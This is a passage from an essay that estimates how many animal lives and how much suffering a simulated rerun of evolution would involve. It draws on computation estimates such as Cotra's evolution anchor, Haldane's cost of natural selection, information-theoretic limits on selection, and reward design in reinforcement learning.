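The largest artificial ecosystem described so far held about 60,000 agents at once. Earth has roughly 10^19 insects, more than a hundred trillion for each of those agents. Several people have estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate life on that scale. Most of them wanted to know whether engineers could reach human-level AI by rerunning evolution, so they counted computer operations rather than lives. But their figures can also be used to roughly estimate N, the number of organisms in the formula for expected suffering.

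### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, start from the idea that evolution's important discoveries were in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They count neurons instead of animals because testing an animal's intelligence means letting its brain develop and learn, and a bigger brain takes more computation to simulate. If each of the 10^19 insects had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), to get 10^25 neurons alive at any time. The fruit-fly figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

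The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. To fit a billion years into one, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life, so the speed it needs is 10^25 × 10^9 × the cost per neuron. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.)

| How the program represents neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, in FLOP/s | Total over the year, in FLOP |
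|---|---|---|---|
| In groups, without individual neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| As very simple units | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| As many connected compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation for every 17 minutes of its life.

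The correction helps their argument. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and they say that even a century of progress at the usual rate, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, would not be enough. Such a century would lead to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which just reaches the bottom of the range as printed but is only a thousandth of the corrected figure.

### What an engineer could leave out

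An engineer who only wanted an intelligent machine wouldn't have to copy all of this. Computers run on electricity, so the engineer wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection is also unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and notice when a population had stopped improving. A short test might also reveal as much about a creature's abilities as simulating its whole life.

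Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the computation needed could be reduced by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This range is better read as a sign of how little is known than as an estimate. For the very simple neurons in the table, a reduction of 5 or 10 orders would still leave 3 × 10^39 or 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A reduction of 25 orders would leave 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one modern AI chip could do in a working day, but nobody knows how to achieve a reduction that large.

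Using less computation doesn't always mean simulating fewer lives. Leaving out parasites and doomed mutants removes some of the worst lives in the simulation, and a shorter test gives the animals less time to suffer. But replacing realistic neurons with very simple ones cuts the computation by a factor of more than a thousand without reducing the number of animals.

The group with ten thousand planets could use few of these shortcuts anyway, because rewarding intelligence directly would spoil its count.

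### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler calculation in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the economy. It became known as the evolution anchor, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10% among several ways of guessing how much computation such an AI might need. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the reasoning in full. Cotra's typical ancestor is about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, that each brain did the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP/s, and that this went on for 10^16 seconds:

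**10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP**

Cotra estimates the total computation, whereas Shulman and Bostrom estimate the speed needed to finish in a year. Both calculations use the number 10^25, but it is a number of neurons in theirs and of FLOP/s in hers (10^21 × 10^4).

With very simple neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total about 3,000 times Cotra's. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, a thirtieth as many as Shulman and Bostrom assume. At 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, each neuron gets 33 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 1,000. The remaining factor of three comes from time. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago and rounds down to 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Of these differences, perhaps only the number of neurons is a disagreement about biology that an experiment could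 easily settle.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, agrees that the computation needed for all other animals is negligible compared with that for nematodes. That depends on how many neurons a typical insect has. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^19 insects with fruit-fly brains would need three times as much computation as all the nematodes. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons, they would need a tenth as much as the nematodes.

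### The world around the neurons

Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment too, just as a program that plays the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as the player. He suggests two reference points for the computation this would take: the video game Minecraft, which runs on a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the supercomputers that simulate the atmosphere.

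Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates that simulating the environment for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP using Minecraft, or 4 × 10^29 using an atmospheric model. Both are negligible beside 10^41. But the Minecraft figure is for a single copy, which is designed for a few players, and the simulation would have to hold 10^21 worms.

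A fairer test would give the environment as much computation as the neurons, which would only double the total. Spread over Earth's surface, 10^25 FLOP/s is about 2 × 10^10 for each square metre, enough to give every patch five metres square its own computer running Minecraft. That seems like a lot for weather and landscape, but much less for bodies, because each square metre contains two million worms. Each worm's share is 10,000 FLOP/s, which has to cover its muscles, its gut and the soil it pushes through.

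Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt review, lists bodies among the missing pieces. A rerun needs an environment, sensors and limbs to connect brains to it, and a way to represent every kind of brain that evolution could have produced. She thinks the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total computation, but doesn't put a number on it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up.

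The most extreme proposal is to simulate everything down to the molecules. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* argues against treating neurons as special, because natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, and a heart or a gut affects survival as much as a brain does. The post assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for all other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. It gives the total as 10^70 operations, but these inputs multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt also found.

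Even 10^60 is too low for a real molecular simulation. The oceans alone contain about a thousand times more atoms than the post's estimate for the whole living world, and one operation per second is far too few to track how an atom interacts with its neighbours. The argument shows that 10^41 isn't a strict upper limit, but no one has given a reason to think that intelligence depends on the position of each water molecule. The artificial worlds in the previous section produced parasites and foraging trips without any chemistry.

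### Limits from energy

Another approach avoids counting animals altogether. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt describe, divided one by the other to get about 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because an arithmetic operation takes hundreds of erasures, real systems waste energy, most sunlight never reaches an organism, and Earth is much warmer than the 3 kelvin he had started from. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. (Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45 as Cotra's own figure, but hers was 10^41.)

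Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this limit by assuming that sunlight does no more computation per joule than a human body does. They arrived at 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's total. But the method they describe gives about 4 × 10^46 FLOP for a billion years of sunlight, if a body uses about 100 joules a second and its brain does 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching 2 × 10^40 requires dividing that by about two million, presumably to account for sunlight that does no computing. The result therefore depends much more on that reduction than on the efficiency of the human body.

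An upper limit on how much nature computed does not limit the resources needed to simulate it. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield estimates that simulating a nematode's nervous system takes about 9 joules an hour, around 2,000 times what a real worm of that size uses.

Winfield also estimated the energy needed to evolve a human-level mind. Simulating and testing one creature with a brain like ours would take about 0.1 exajoules (10^17 joules). He multiplied this by a million to cover population size, generations, competing species and failed attempts, and got 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The million is very optimistic, as he says, because a hundred creatures in each of ten species, evolving for a hundred generations, with ten attempts at the whole process, would already require a million simulated creatures.

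Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP would take far more energy. The best AI chips of the mid-2020s do roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so they would need 10^29 joules, which is nearly 190 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

### Present and future computers

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough computation to simulate Cotra's worms for two seconds. If the largest training runs of 2026 used a hundred times as much, each would cover a little over three minutes of the roughly 300 million years.

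Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used in AI training has recently grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that pace it would take about 25 years to get from 2 × 10^27 FLOP to 10^41, but the pace can't last that long without enormous gains in efficiency. With today's chips, the final run would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years. Better training algorithms wouldn't help, because they don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm.

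Repeating evolution might be far more feasible for a civilization that could collect all of its star's light. The Sun emits 10^29 joules in less than five minutes. At Cotra's rates and with today's chips, simulating ten thousand planets for a billion years each would take about three months of the Sun's total output. One planet with Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neurons would take about ten days, but with the most detailed neurons in the table it would take around 300,000 years. Whether repeating evolution would be trivial or impossible for such a civilization therefore depends mainly on the level of detail.

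### From computation to lives

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. The bottom of that range can't include bacteria, because 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If these cells live a year on average and have always been about as numerous, roughly 2 × 10^40 have lived over the past 3.5 billion years, so the top of Baum's range is essentially a count of microbes.

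For animals, as for trained agents, time is a better measure than the number of individuals. One animal-year is a year in the life of one animal, so a population of a thousand adds a thousand animal-years every year, however often its members die and are replaced. The table applies present-day animal numbers to the whole of animal history, which must overstate the animal-years in the early part.

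| Which animals count | Alive at once | Years | Animal-years | Lives, if the average is five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals with neurons | 10^21 | 600 million | 6 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 |
| Arthropods and vertebrates | 10^20 | 500 million | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Vertebrates only | 10^14 | 500 million | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^23 |

The first row uses Cotra's figure for worms. The second assumes ten times as many arthropods as the 10^19 insects in an estimate that goes back to 1952, because copepods are extremely numerous. The number of vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, is an assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The average lifespan of five weeks is also only illustrative. It covers both adults that live for years and young that die within days, and it would be much shorter if every fish egg counted as a life.

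The gap between the rows is larger than any of these uncertainties. The first row has about 12 million times as many animal-years as the last. If nematodes had a one-in-12-million chance of being sentient, and would suffer as much as fish if they were, their expected suffering would equal that of all vertebrates, assuming vertebrates are certainly sentient. Many people will see this as a good reason to distrust multiplying animal-years by the probability of sentience, or to assume that a worm's experiences would be far weaker than a fish's.

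The number of animal-years that a computing budget can simulate is the budget in FLOP divided by the FLOP/s each animal needs and by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year. The next table is based on very simple simulated neurons for every animal except the nematode and the human, for which it uses Cotra's figures.

| Simulated animal | FLOP/s each | Animal-years from 10^41 FLOP | Animal-years from GPT-4's training budget |
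|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 3 × 10^29 | 70 trillion |
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 3 × 10^25 | 7 billion |
| Fish with 10 million neurons | 10^10 | 3 × 10^23 | 70 million |
| Human | 10^15 | 3 × 10^18 | 700 |

The last column matters more for the near future than anything about repeating natural history. Developers already have enough computing power to simulate the neurons of a great many small animals in crude detail. They lack a program that would make those neurons behave like a fish, and whether such crude neurons could feel anything is a separate question.

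The same amount of computation can therefore simulate very different numbers of lives. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* considers reruns that cover only part of the history and give every individual a human brain. A thousand generations of 10,000 individuals is ten million lives. A hundred thousand generations of a million individuals, meant to represent the evolution of our species, is 10^11 lives, and a million generations of a billion individuals, meant to represent mammals, is 10^15. If simulating a human brain for 30 years takes about 10^24 FLOP, these reruns would take 10^31, 10^35 and 10^39 FLOP, the low ends of the essay's ranges. The mammal version would use a hundredth as much computation as Cotra's simulation of worms and contain several quadrillion times fewer lives, though each would be far more likely to matter.

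These smaller reruns follow a single line of descent. Real mammals evolved among prey, predators, competitors and parasites. If a simulation has to include these as well, they will make up most of its animals.

### If Earth was lucky

All these estimates assume that one intelligent species normally takes about as much evolution as it took on Earth, but Earth may have been unusually lucky. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because only intelligent creatures can ask how hard it is to evolve. Even if intelligence arose on just one planet in 10^1000, everyone who wondered about it would come from a planet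 where it had evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves often. Suppose that two theories seem equally likely, one on which intelligence arises on a tenth of living planets and another on which it arises on one in a million. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if our civilization were picked at random from all civilizations. On both theories, every civilization finds intelligence on its own planet, so finding it on ours leaves the odds even. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like us exist. There would be 100,000 times as many on the first theory, so the odds become 100,000 to 1 in its favour.

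The second approach implies that Earth was probably not very lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it implies this almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people find objectionable. Anyone who rejects this approach has to look for evidence that the selection effect can't have produced.

The timing of intelligence on Earth is evidence about how many hard steps its evolution required, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson showed that if intelligence needs n hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them all within a time T is roughly proportional to T^n. Earth will stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and intelligence took about 4.4 billion of them, or 80%. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so at least this early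 is then roughly 0.8^n, which is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven, and about 1% for twenty. Our history therefore fits a few hard steps much better than dozens. However, this limits only the number of steps, and a single one could still be almost impossible.

Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately. The last ancestor octopuses shared with the other two was a tiny worm-like animal at least 560 million years ago. Evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system is therefore probably not extremely hard, unless that ancestor had some rare feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. There could still be a hard step before nervous systems, or between crows and people.

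N depends heavily on which of these is true, because worlds that fail before nervous systems evolve contain no animals. If the hard step comes after crows evolve, and one in a thousand worlds with crows gets past it, the 6 × 10^29 animal-years in the table become 6 × 10^32 for each intelligent species.

A simulated world can run for longer than a real planet would stay habitable, because its sun never has to burn out. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil starts with the natural fix of multiplying the computation by the number of planets needed for one success. A commenter replied that running N worlds side by side is much less useful than running one world N times as long. With n hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^n. If a planet's chance is q, a single world needs to run only about (1/q)^(1/n) times as long to have roughly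 even odds.

Erdil takes q to be 10^-20 over ten billion years, based on his reading of Hanson's model of how far apart alien civilizations arise. The table shows how much the number of hard steps matters.

| Hard steps | Separate worlds needed for one expected success | How many times longer a single world must run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 6 | 10^20 | 2,000 |
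| 10 | 10^20 | 100 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably at most a factor of a million. A group that wanted just one intelligent species could therefore avoid simulating an astronomical number of failed worlds by running one world for longer. This wouldn't help anyone measure how often intelligence evolves on a planet like Earth, because they would have to stop each run when a real planet would become uninhabitable.

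Running a simulated world for longer also wouldn't work if evolution can reach a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the first nervous system to appear usually becomes dominant and prevents a better design from evolving. A world that started with the wrong design could then run for a trillion years, producing more animals but never human-level intelligence.

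## How much death and pain selection requires

Earth's history may contain 5 × 10^23 vertebrate lives, but evolution didn't necessarily require them all. A frog's egg that dries out when its pond shrinks would have died whatever its genes, so its death doesn't make one gene variant more common than another. A selective death is a death, or a failure to reproduce, that occurs because of a difference in genotype and so shifts gene frequencies. Only selective deaths produce adaptation, and population geneticists have tried to count them since the 1950s.

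### Haldane's cost of natural selection

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, calculated how many deaths it takes for one gene variant to replace another in a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). His example was the peppered moth. Soot had blackened tree trunks in industrial England, and a gene for dark wings spread as birds ate the pale moths that stood out against the trunks. Birds could halve the share of conspicuous moths in a day. If ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection, only one in 1,024 of the original moths would have survived. Haldane concluded that selection can't act intensely on many genes at once.

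The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene, such as a bacterium. Suppose a share p of the population carries a new, better variant, and the remaining share, q = 1 − p, carries the old one. In each generation, selection kills a fraction k of the old type, so selective deaths remove kq of the population. The survivors refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers, so the old type regains about a share q of them. Its net loss is therefore about kq − kq², or kpq.

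Each generation thus costs kq in deaths and advances the new variant by kpq. Dividing the first by the second gives a cost of 1/p for each unit of progress, and k has dropped out. Adding up this cost from the starting share p₀ to the whole population gives

**D = ∫ (1/p) dp = ln(1/p₀)**

where D is the total number of selective deaths, as a multiple of the population size. For a variant that starts in one organism in 10,000, D is 9.2. It is 4.6 for a variant that starts in one in 100, and 13.8 for one in a million.

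The table applies this to a population of a million in which 100 organisms carry the new variant at first.

| Share of the old type killed per generation | Generations until 99.99% carry the new variant | Selective deaths | Lives in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,830 | 9.2 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 175 | 8.8 million | 175 million |
| 50% | 27 | 6.9 million | 27 million |
| 100% | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

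Selection that is ten times weaker kills a tenth as many organisms per generation but takes ten times as long to spread a new variant, so the total number of deaths hardly changes unless selection is very severe. With weak selection, more than nine-tenths of the deaths happen before half the population has the variant, because while the variant is rare, nearly every death makes room for another organism of the old type.

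Weak selection also requires many more lives to get the same result. The first row has only slightly more selective deaths than the second, but ten times as many organisms live and die.

Animals have two copies of most genes, which raises the number of deaths required. Haldane estimated that replacing one gene variant with another takes selective deaths equal to 10 to 100 times the population, depending mainly on how much a single copy of the new variant helps, and took 30 times as typical. He also guessed that selection usually lowers a species' fitness by about 10%, which would allow one replacement every 300 generations. Two species that differ at 1,000 genes would then take at least 300,000 generations to diverge, with selective deaths equal to 30,000 times the population. He expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

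### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Selection adds deaths only when it is hard, meaning that it kills a badly adapted organism regardless of its competitors, as a frost kills every plant unable to tolerate it. Under soft selection, a fixed number of organisms survive, and genes influence only which ones. In a stable population, a pair of frogs will lose nearly all its young whether or not any gene is spreading, so selective deaths can replace accidental ones. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, a page from an online textbook, argues that the conflict between Haldane's speed limit and the observed pace of evolution disappears under soft selection.

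*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reviews several other objections. Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970 that Haldane had compared the average organism with an ideal one that carries every favourable variant and probably doesn't exist. Comparing the average organism with the best one alive gives a limit of about one replacement every 20 generations, if each variant gives an advantage of 1% and the population is a million. This changes the speed limit, but each replacement still requires its selective deaths.

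Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein found a limit that doesn't depend on an ideal organism. Selective deaths have to come out of the surplus offspring, so if each adult has b young, the shortest possible interval between replacements is

**ln(1/p₀) / ln(b)**

generations. With p₀ at one in 10,000, the interval is 97 generations if b is 1.1 and 13 if b is 2. With the frogs' 5,000 young per adult, it is about one generation. This assumes that every early death is selective and that each organism has one copy of each gene, but it shows how much adaptation a large surplus could support.

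Matheson and colleagues were the first to measure what share of deaths is selective, using data from an experiment on thale cress, a small weed. The experiment compared 517 genotypes under eight combinations of location, water and crowding. The selective share ranged from 8.5% to 95%, and was highest in crowded, dry pots in Madrid. Haldane's assumption of 10% therefore looks too low, at least in these artificial conditions. A higher share means that a larger proportion of deaths contributes to adaptation, regardless of how many plants die.

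The number of deaths also depends on the stage of life at which selection acts, because D multiplies the number of organisms alive at that stage. If a frog variant spreads by helping eggs survive, the death toll is 9.2 times the number of eggs, or 92,000 eggs per breeding pair. If it spreads by helping adults survive, the toll is about 18 adults per pair. Far fewer adults die, but they are much more likely than eggs to be sentient.

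### One death can serve many genes

Haldane counted the deaths required for each gene replacement separately. In truncation selection, a breeder or a program ranks all the organisms and removes those below a cut-off. Each organism removed tends to carry poor variants of many genes, so its death contributes to many replacements.

Suppose 1,000 genes each have a good and a bad variant, equally common and independent. The average organism has 500 good variants, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a program deletes the worse half of the population, the survivors average 512.6. If the program instead culled separately for each gene, achieving the same change would leave about one organism in 66 billion alive.

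John Maynard Smith used truncation selection in 1968 to argue that Haldane's limit wasn't a problem. Matheson and colleagues object that he also assumed the surviving half could always replace the population, so it is unclear how much of his result came from truncation. Wild animals aren't selected by a single ranking, since one with excellent genes can still be killed by a predator on its first day. But a ranking is easy to compute in a simulation, and the genetic algorithms engineers use already select this way.

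### Selection through fewer births

Selection doesn't require early deaths. If every organism in the population of a million lives to the same age, but those with the old variant have 1% fewer young, the new variant spreads exactly as in the first row of the table. The 9.2 million selective deaths are replaced by 9.2 million young that are never born. Haldane treated lower fertility as equivalent to death, which is correct for gene frequencies but not for suffering, because an animal that is never born doesn't suffer.

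Selection can act even before conception. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay about limits on the speed of evolution, points out that competition among sperm can change gene frequencies without any animal dying or failing to reproduce.

This doesn't remove ordinary death, because each generation must die if the next is to replace it. The first row still contains 1.8 billion lives. All of them could in principle be long, because selection only requires that some organisms leave more descendants than others.

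### How much information selection can add

A single gene replacement is a poor guide to what it takes to build an animal, so biologists have tried to measure the information that selection puts into a genome. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so fixing one of the four DNA letters at a given place takes two bits.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information by how unlikely the result would be by chance, so a variant that rises from a share p₀ to the whole population adds log₂(1/p₀) bits. The selective deaths required, known as Haldane's cost of selection, equal ln(1/p₀) times the population size, or about 0.69 (ln 2) times the population size for each bit. Kimura estimated that selection lowers fitness by about 0.2, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation,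 and that around 10^8 bits had accumulated since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago.

A limit based on family size has a similar order of magnitude. If two of every 16 children survive, selection keeps one in eight, which provides at most three bits of information per generation. The forum post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used this argument, but later added that simulations of a sexual population did not match its conclusions.

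Sex can greatly increase the gain per generation because it can combine good variants from different parents. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 that a population relying on mutation alone gains up to about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. The rate depends on the square root because the gain grows with the standard deviation, which is proportional to the square root of the number of genes. In the truncation example, survivors with a genome of 1,000 genes gained 12.6 good variants in one generation. MacKay assumed that each good variant adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the other genes. Real genes interact, so his rate is probably much too high for most organisms.

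Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the range of likely outcomes away from what chance would produce. Raising the probability of a variant from 50% to 60% gives only 0.03 bits, but doing this at 10,000 independent genes gives 290. Their limit is

**bits gained per generation ≤ m × population size × C**

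where C measures how unequally the organisms reproduce. The multiplier m is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 when selection picks both parents. If the worse half of the population has no young and the better half reproduces equally, C is 1.

Selection is most efficient under this limit when it is weak. Strong selection makes a good variant spread faster, but much of that selection is wasted if the variant would have taken over the population anyway. In one simulation, a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits of information while fitness typically varied by about 4%. Earlier limits such as Kimura's were stricter because they left out chance.

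### A lower bound for an animal genome

Together, these results give a rough idea of how many selective deaths an animal's genome requires. The table uses Kimura's 10^8 bits and a population of a million. In every row except the first, selection is assumed to remove half the population each generation.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Generations | Selective deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 350 million | 7 × 10^13 |
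| MacKay, mutation only | 1 | 100 million | 5 × 10^13 |
| MacKay, with recombination | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^9 |
| The limit of Hledík and colleagues, with sex | 2 million | 50 | 2.5 × 10^7 |

The last row is a mathematical minimum that real populations are unlikely to approach. But even the figure in the first row is only about one seven-billionth of the number of vertebrates that may have lived. By this measure, almost none of the death in natural history was needed to produce any one species' genome.

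The size of the genome is one weak point in the estimate. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that selection acts against changes in at least 7% of the human genome. Counting two bits for each of these positions gives 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, which would roughly quadruple the first two rows. They also explain why this count is unreliable. In a model where every position affects the value of every other, a random genome of five million letters reaches a local peak after only about 17 improvements. Any further single change is harmful, so all five million letters count, giving ten million bits, even though selection has left nearly all of them unchanged.

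Keeping the information also requires selective deaths, because mutations continually damage it. Haldane showed in 1937 that the resulting loss of fitness depends on how often harmful mutations arise, not on how severe they are. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* cites an estimate of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person, which under hard selection would let only e^(−2.2), or 11%, of fertilised eggs reach adulthood. At that rate, maintaining a genome for the 350 million generations in the first row would take about 3 × 10^14 selective deaths, more than four times as many as improving it. In a simulation, the programmer can lower the mutation rate.

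The estimate also assumes that every step towards the final genome is an improvement and that the population finds each step without delay. These assumptions are optimistic, as the evolution of EQU in Avida shows. The best-studied program needed 35 instructions for EQU, which amount to about 165 bits with 26 possible instructions at each position. By Kimura's conversion, evolving them would require about 400,000 selective deaths in a population of 3,600. The actual runs made up to 57 million copies each, and more than half still failed to evolve EQU.

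### Learning needs better and worse

These calculations do not include pain. Selection needs variants to differ in how often they are copied, and the thale cress in Madrid met that condition, presumably without feeling anything. Pain becomes relevant when organisms learn during their lives, because learning requires some signal that one action went better than another.

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Suppose going left earns −3 and going right earns −1. Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 7 and 9, so the program still learns to go right, but neither reward is negative.

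The same works for a long series of actions if every possible series has the same length. Adding a constant c to each reward over T steps raises every total by cT, which leaves their order unchanged. It also works for an agent that runs forever and discounts the future by a factor γ at each step. Every total then rises by

**c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)**

With γ at 0.9 and c at 5, for example, each total rises by 50, and the best policy remains the best.

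Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step, and two routes lead out in 4 and 10 steps. Their totals are −4 and −10, so the agent learns the short route. If the programmer adds 2 to every step, the totals become +4 and +10, so the long route scores higher than the short one, and never leaving scores higher still.

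The programmer can fix this by crediting the agent with the 2 points for each remaining step after it leaves, up to a fixed total of, say, 20 steps from the start. The short route then earns 4 + 32 = 36 points and the long one 10 + 20 = 30. The difference is 6 points, as in the original maze, and every signal is positive. The program can calculate the credit when the episode ends, so the agent doesn't have to keep running.

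Death poses the same problem for an animal. Suppose a meadow provides 3 units of reward a day with a 10% daily risk of death, and a wood provides 1 unit with a 2% risk. An animal can expect to live 10 days in the meadow and 50 in the wood, for total rewards of 30 and 50. Subtracting 0.6 from each day's reward changes the totals to 24 and 20, which makes the meadow the better choice. A constant added to every day's reward therefore acts as a value placed on staying alive. If felt rewards worked like this, selection would have some influence over how good an ordinary day feels. This fits Browning and Veit's suggestion that being alive might feel mildly good in itself.

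Making all rewards positive would not necessarily prevent suffering. Many learning systems respond to the difference between the reward they got and the one they expected. An agent that expects 5 and gets 3 has an error of −2. If all rewards rise by 10 and the agent learns to expect 15, getting 13 still produces an error of −2. If suffering corresponds to these negative errors, adding a constant to every reward would not reduce it once the agent had adjusted.

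Brains may also lack a single scale of pleasure and pain that could be shifted. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are two different types of experience. An artificial mind might still have what some writers call "gradients of bliss", in which a burn would feel less wonderful than usual instead of painful. The essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* treats the origin of mixed motivation as central to whether such a mind is possible, but its author admits to being very confused about the answer. The reward calculation shows only that the requirements of learning don't rule it out.

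### Why evolution might have made pain so strong

One common explanation for why the worst experiences usually outweigh the best is that an animal can lose more in a moment than it can gain. Suppose an animal can expect to have ten more young. A successful mating might add one, and a good meal much less, but a fatal bite takes away all ten. Selection should then produce much stronger reactions to a bite than to a meal. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an explanation of this imbalance based on evolutionary fitness. The essay adds that most people wouldn't accept some minutes of torture in return for an equally long experience of any other kind.

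False alarms add to the suffering. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares defences such as pain and fear to a smoke detector, which is worth having even if it often goes off when someone makes toast. If fleeing does an animal 1 unit of harm and being caught does 1,000, it should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. If alarms feel bad, most of that suffering happens when there is no predator, even though the system is working as well as it can.

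Both explanations concern how strongly an animal should react, and a strong reaction isn't necessarily painful. They also depend on the circumstances in which animals evolved. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman sets those circumstances aside and considers computers built to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible from a given amount of energy. According to Knutsson's reply (2017), Shulman holds that the two would be equally efficient. If so, human pain might exceed human pleasure because of our evolutionary history, and designed minds could have pleasures as intense as the worst pain.

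Knutsson accepts that artificial beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, but disputes the claim about efficiency because comparing pleasure and pain per joule requires a common unit, which nobody has. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if animals act mainly to get rid of unmet needs, the best possible state may be complete contentment, with no pleasure beyond it to match the worst pain.

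A computer uses about as much energy to store +5 as −5, so there is no hardware reason to prefer negative signals. This doesn't determine what would evolve on the ten thousand planets, where nobody chooses the animals' rewards. As long as a single mistake can kill a simulated animal and end its chances to reproduce, selection will favour strong reactions to danger and frequent false alarms, as it has on Earth.

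## Whether intelligence needs predation, scarcity and arms races

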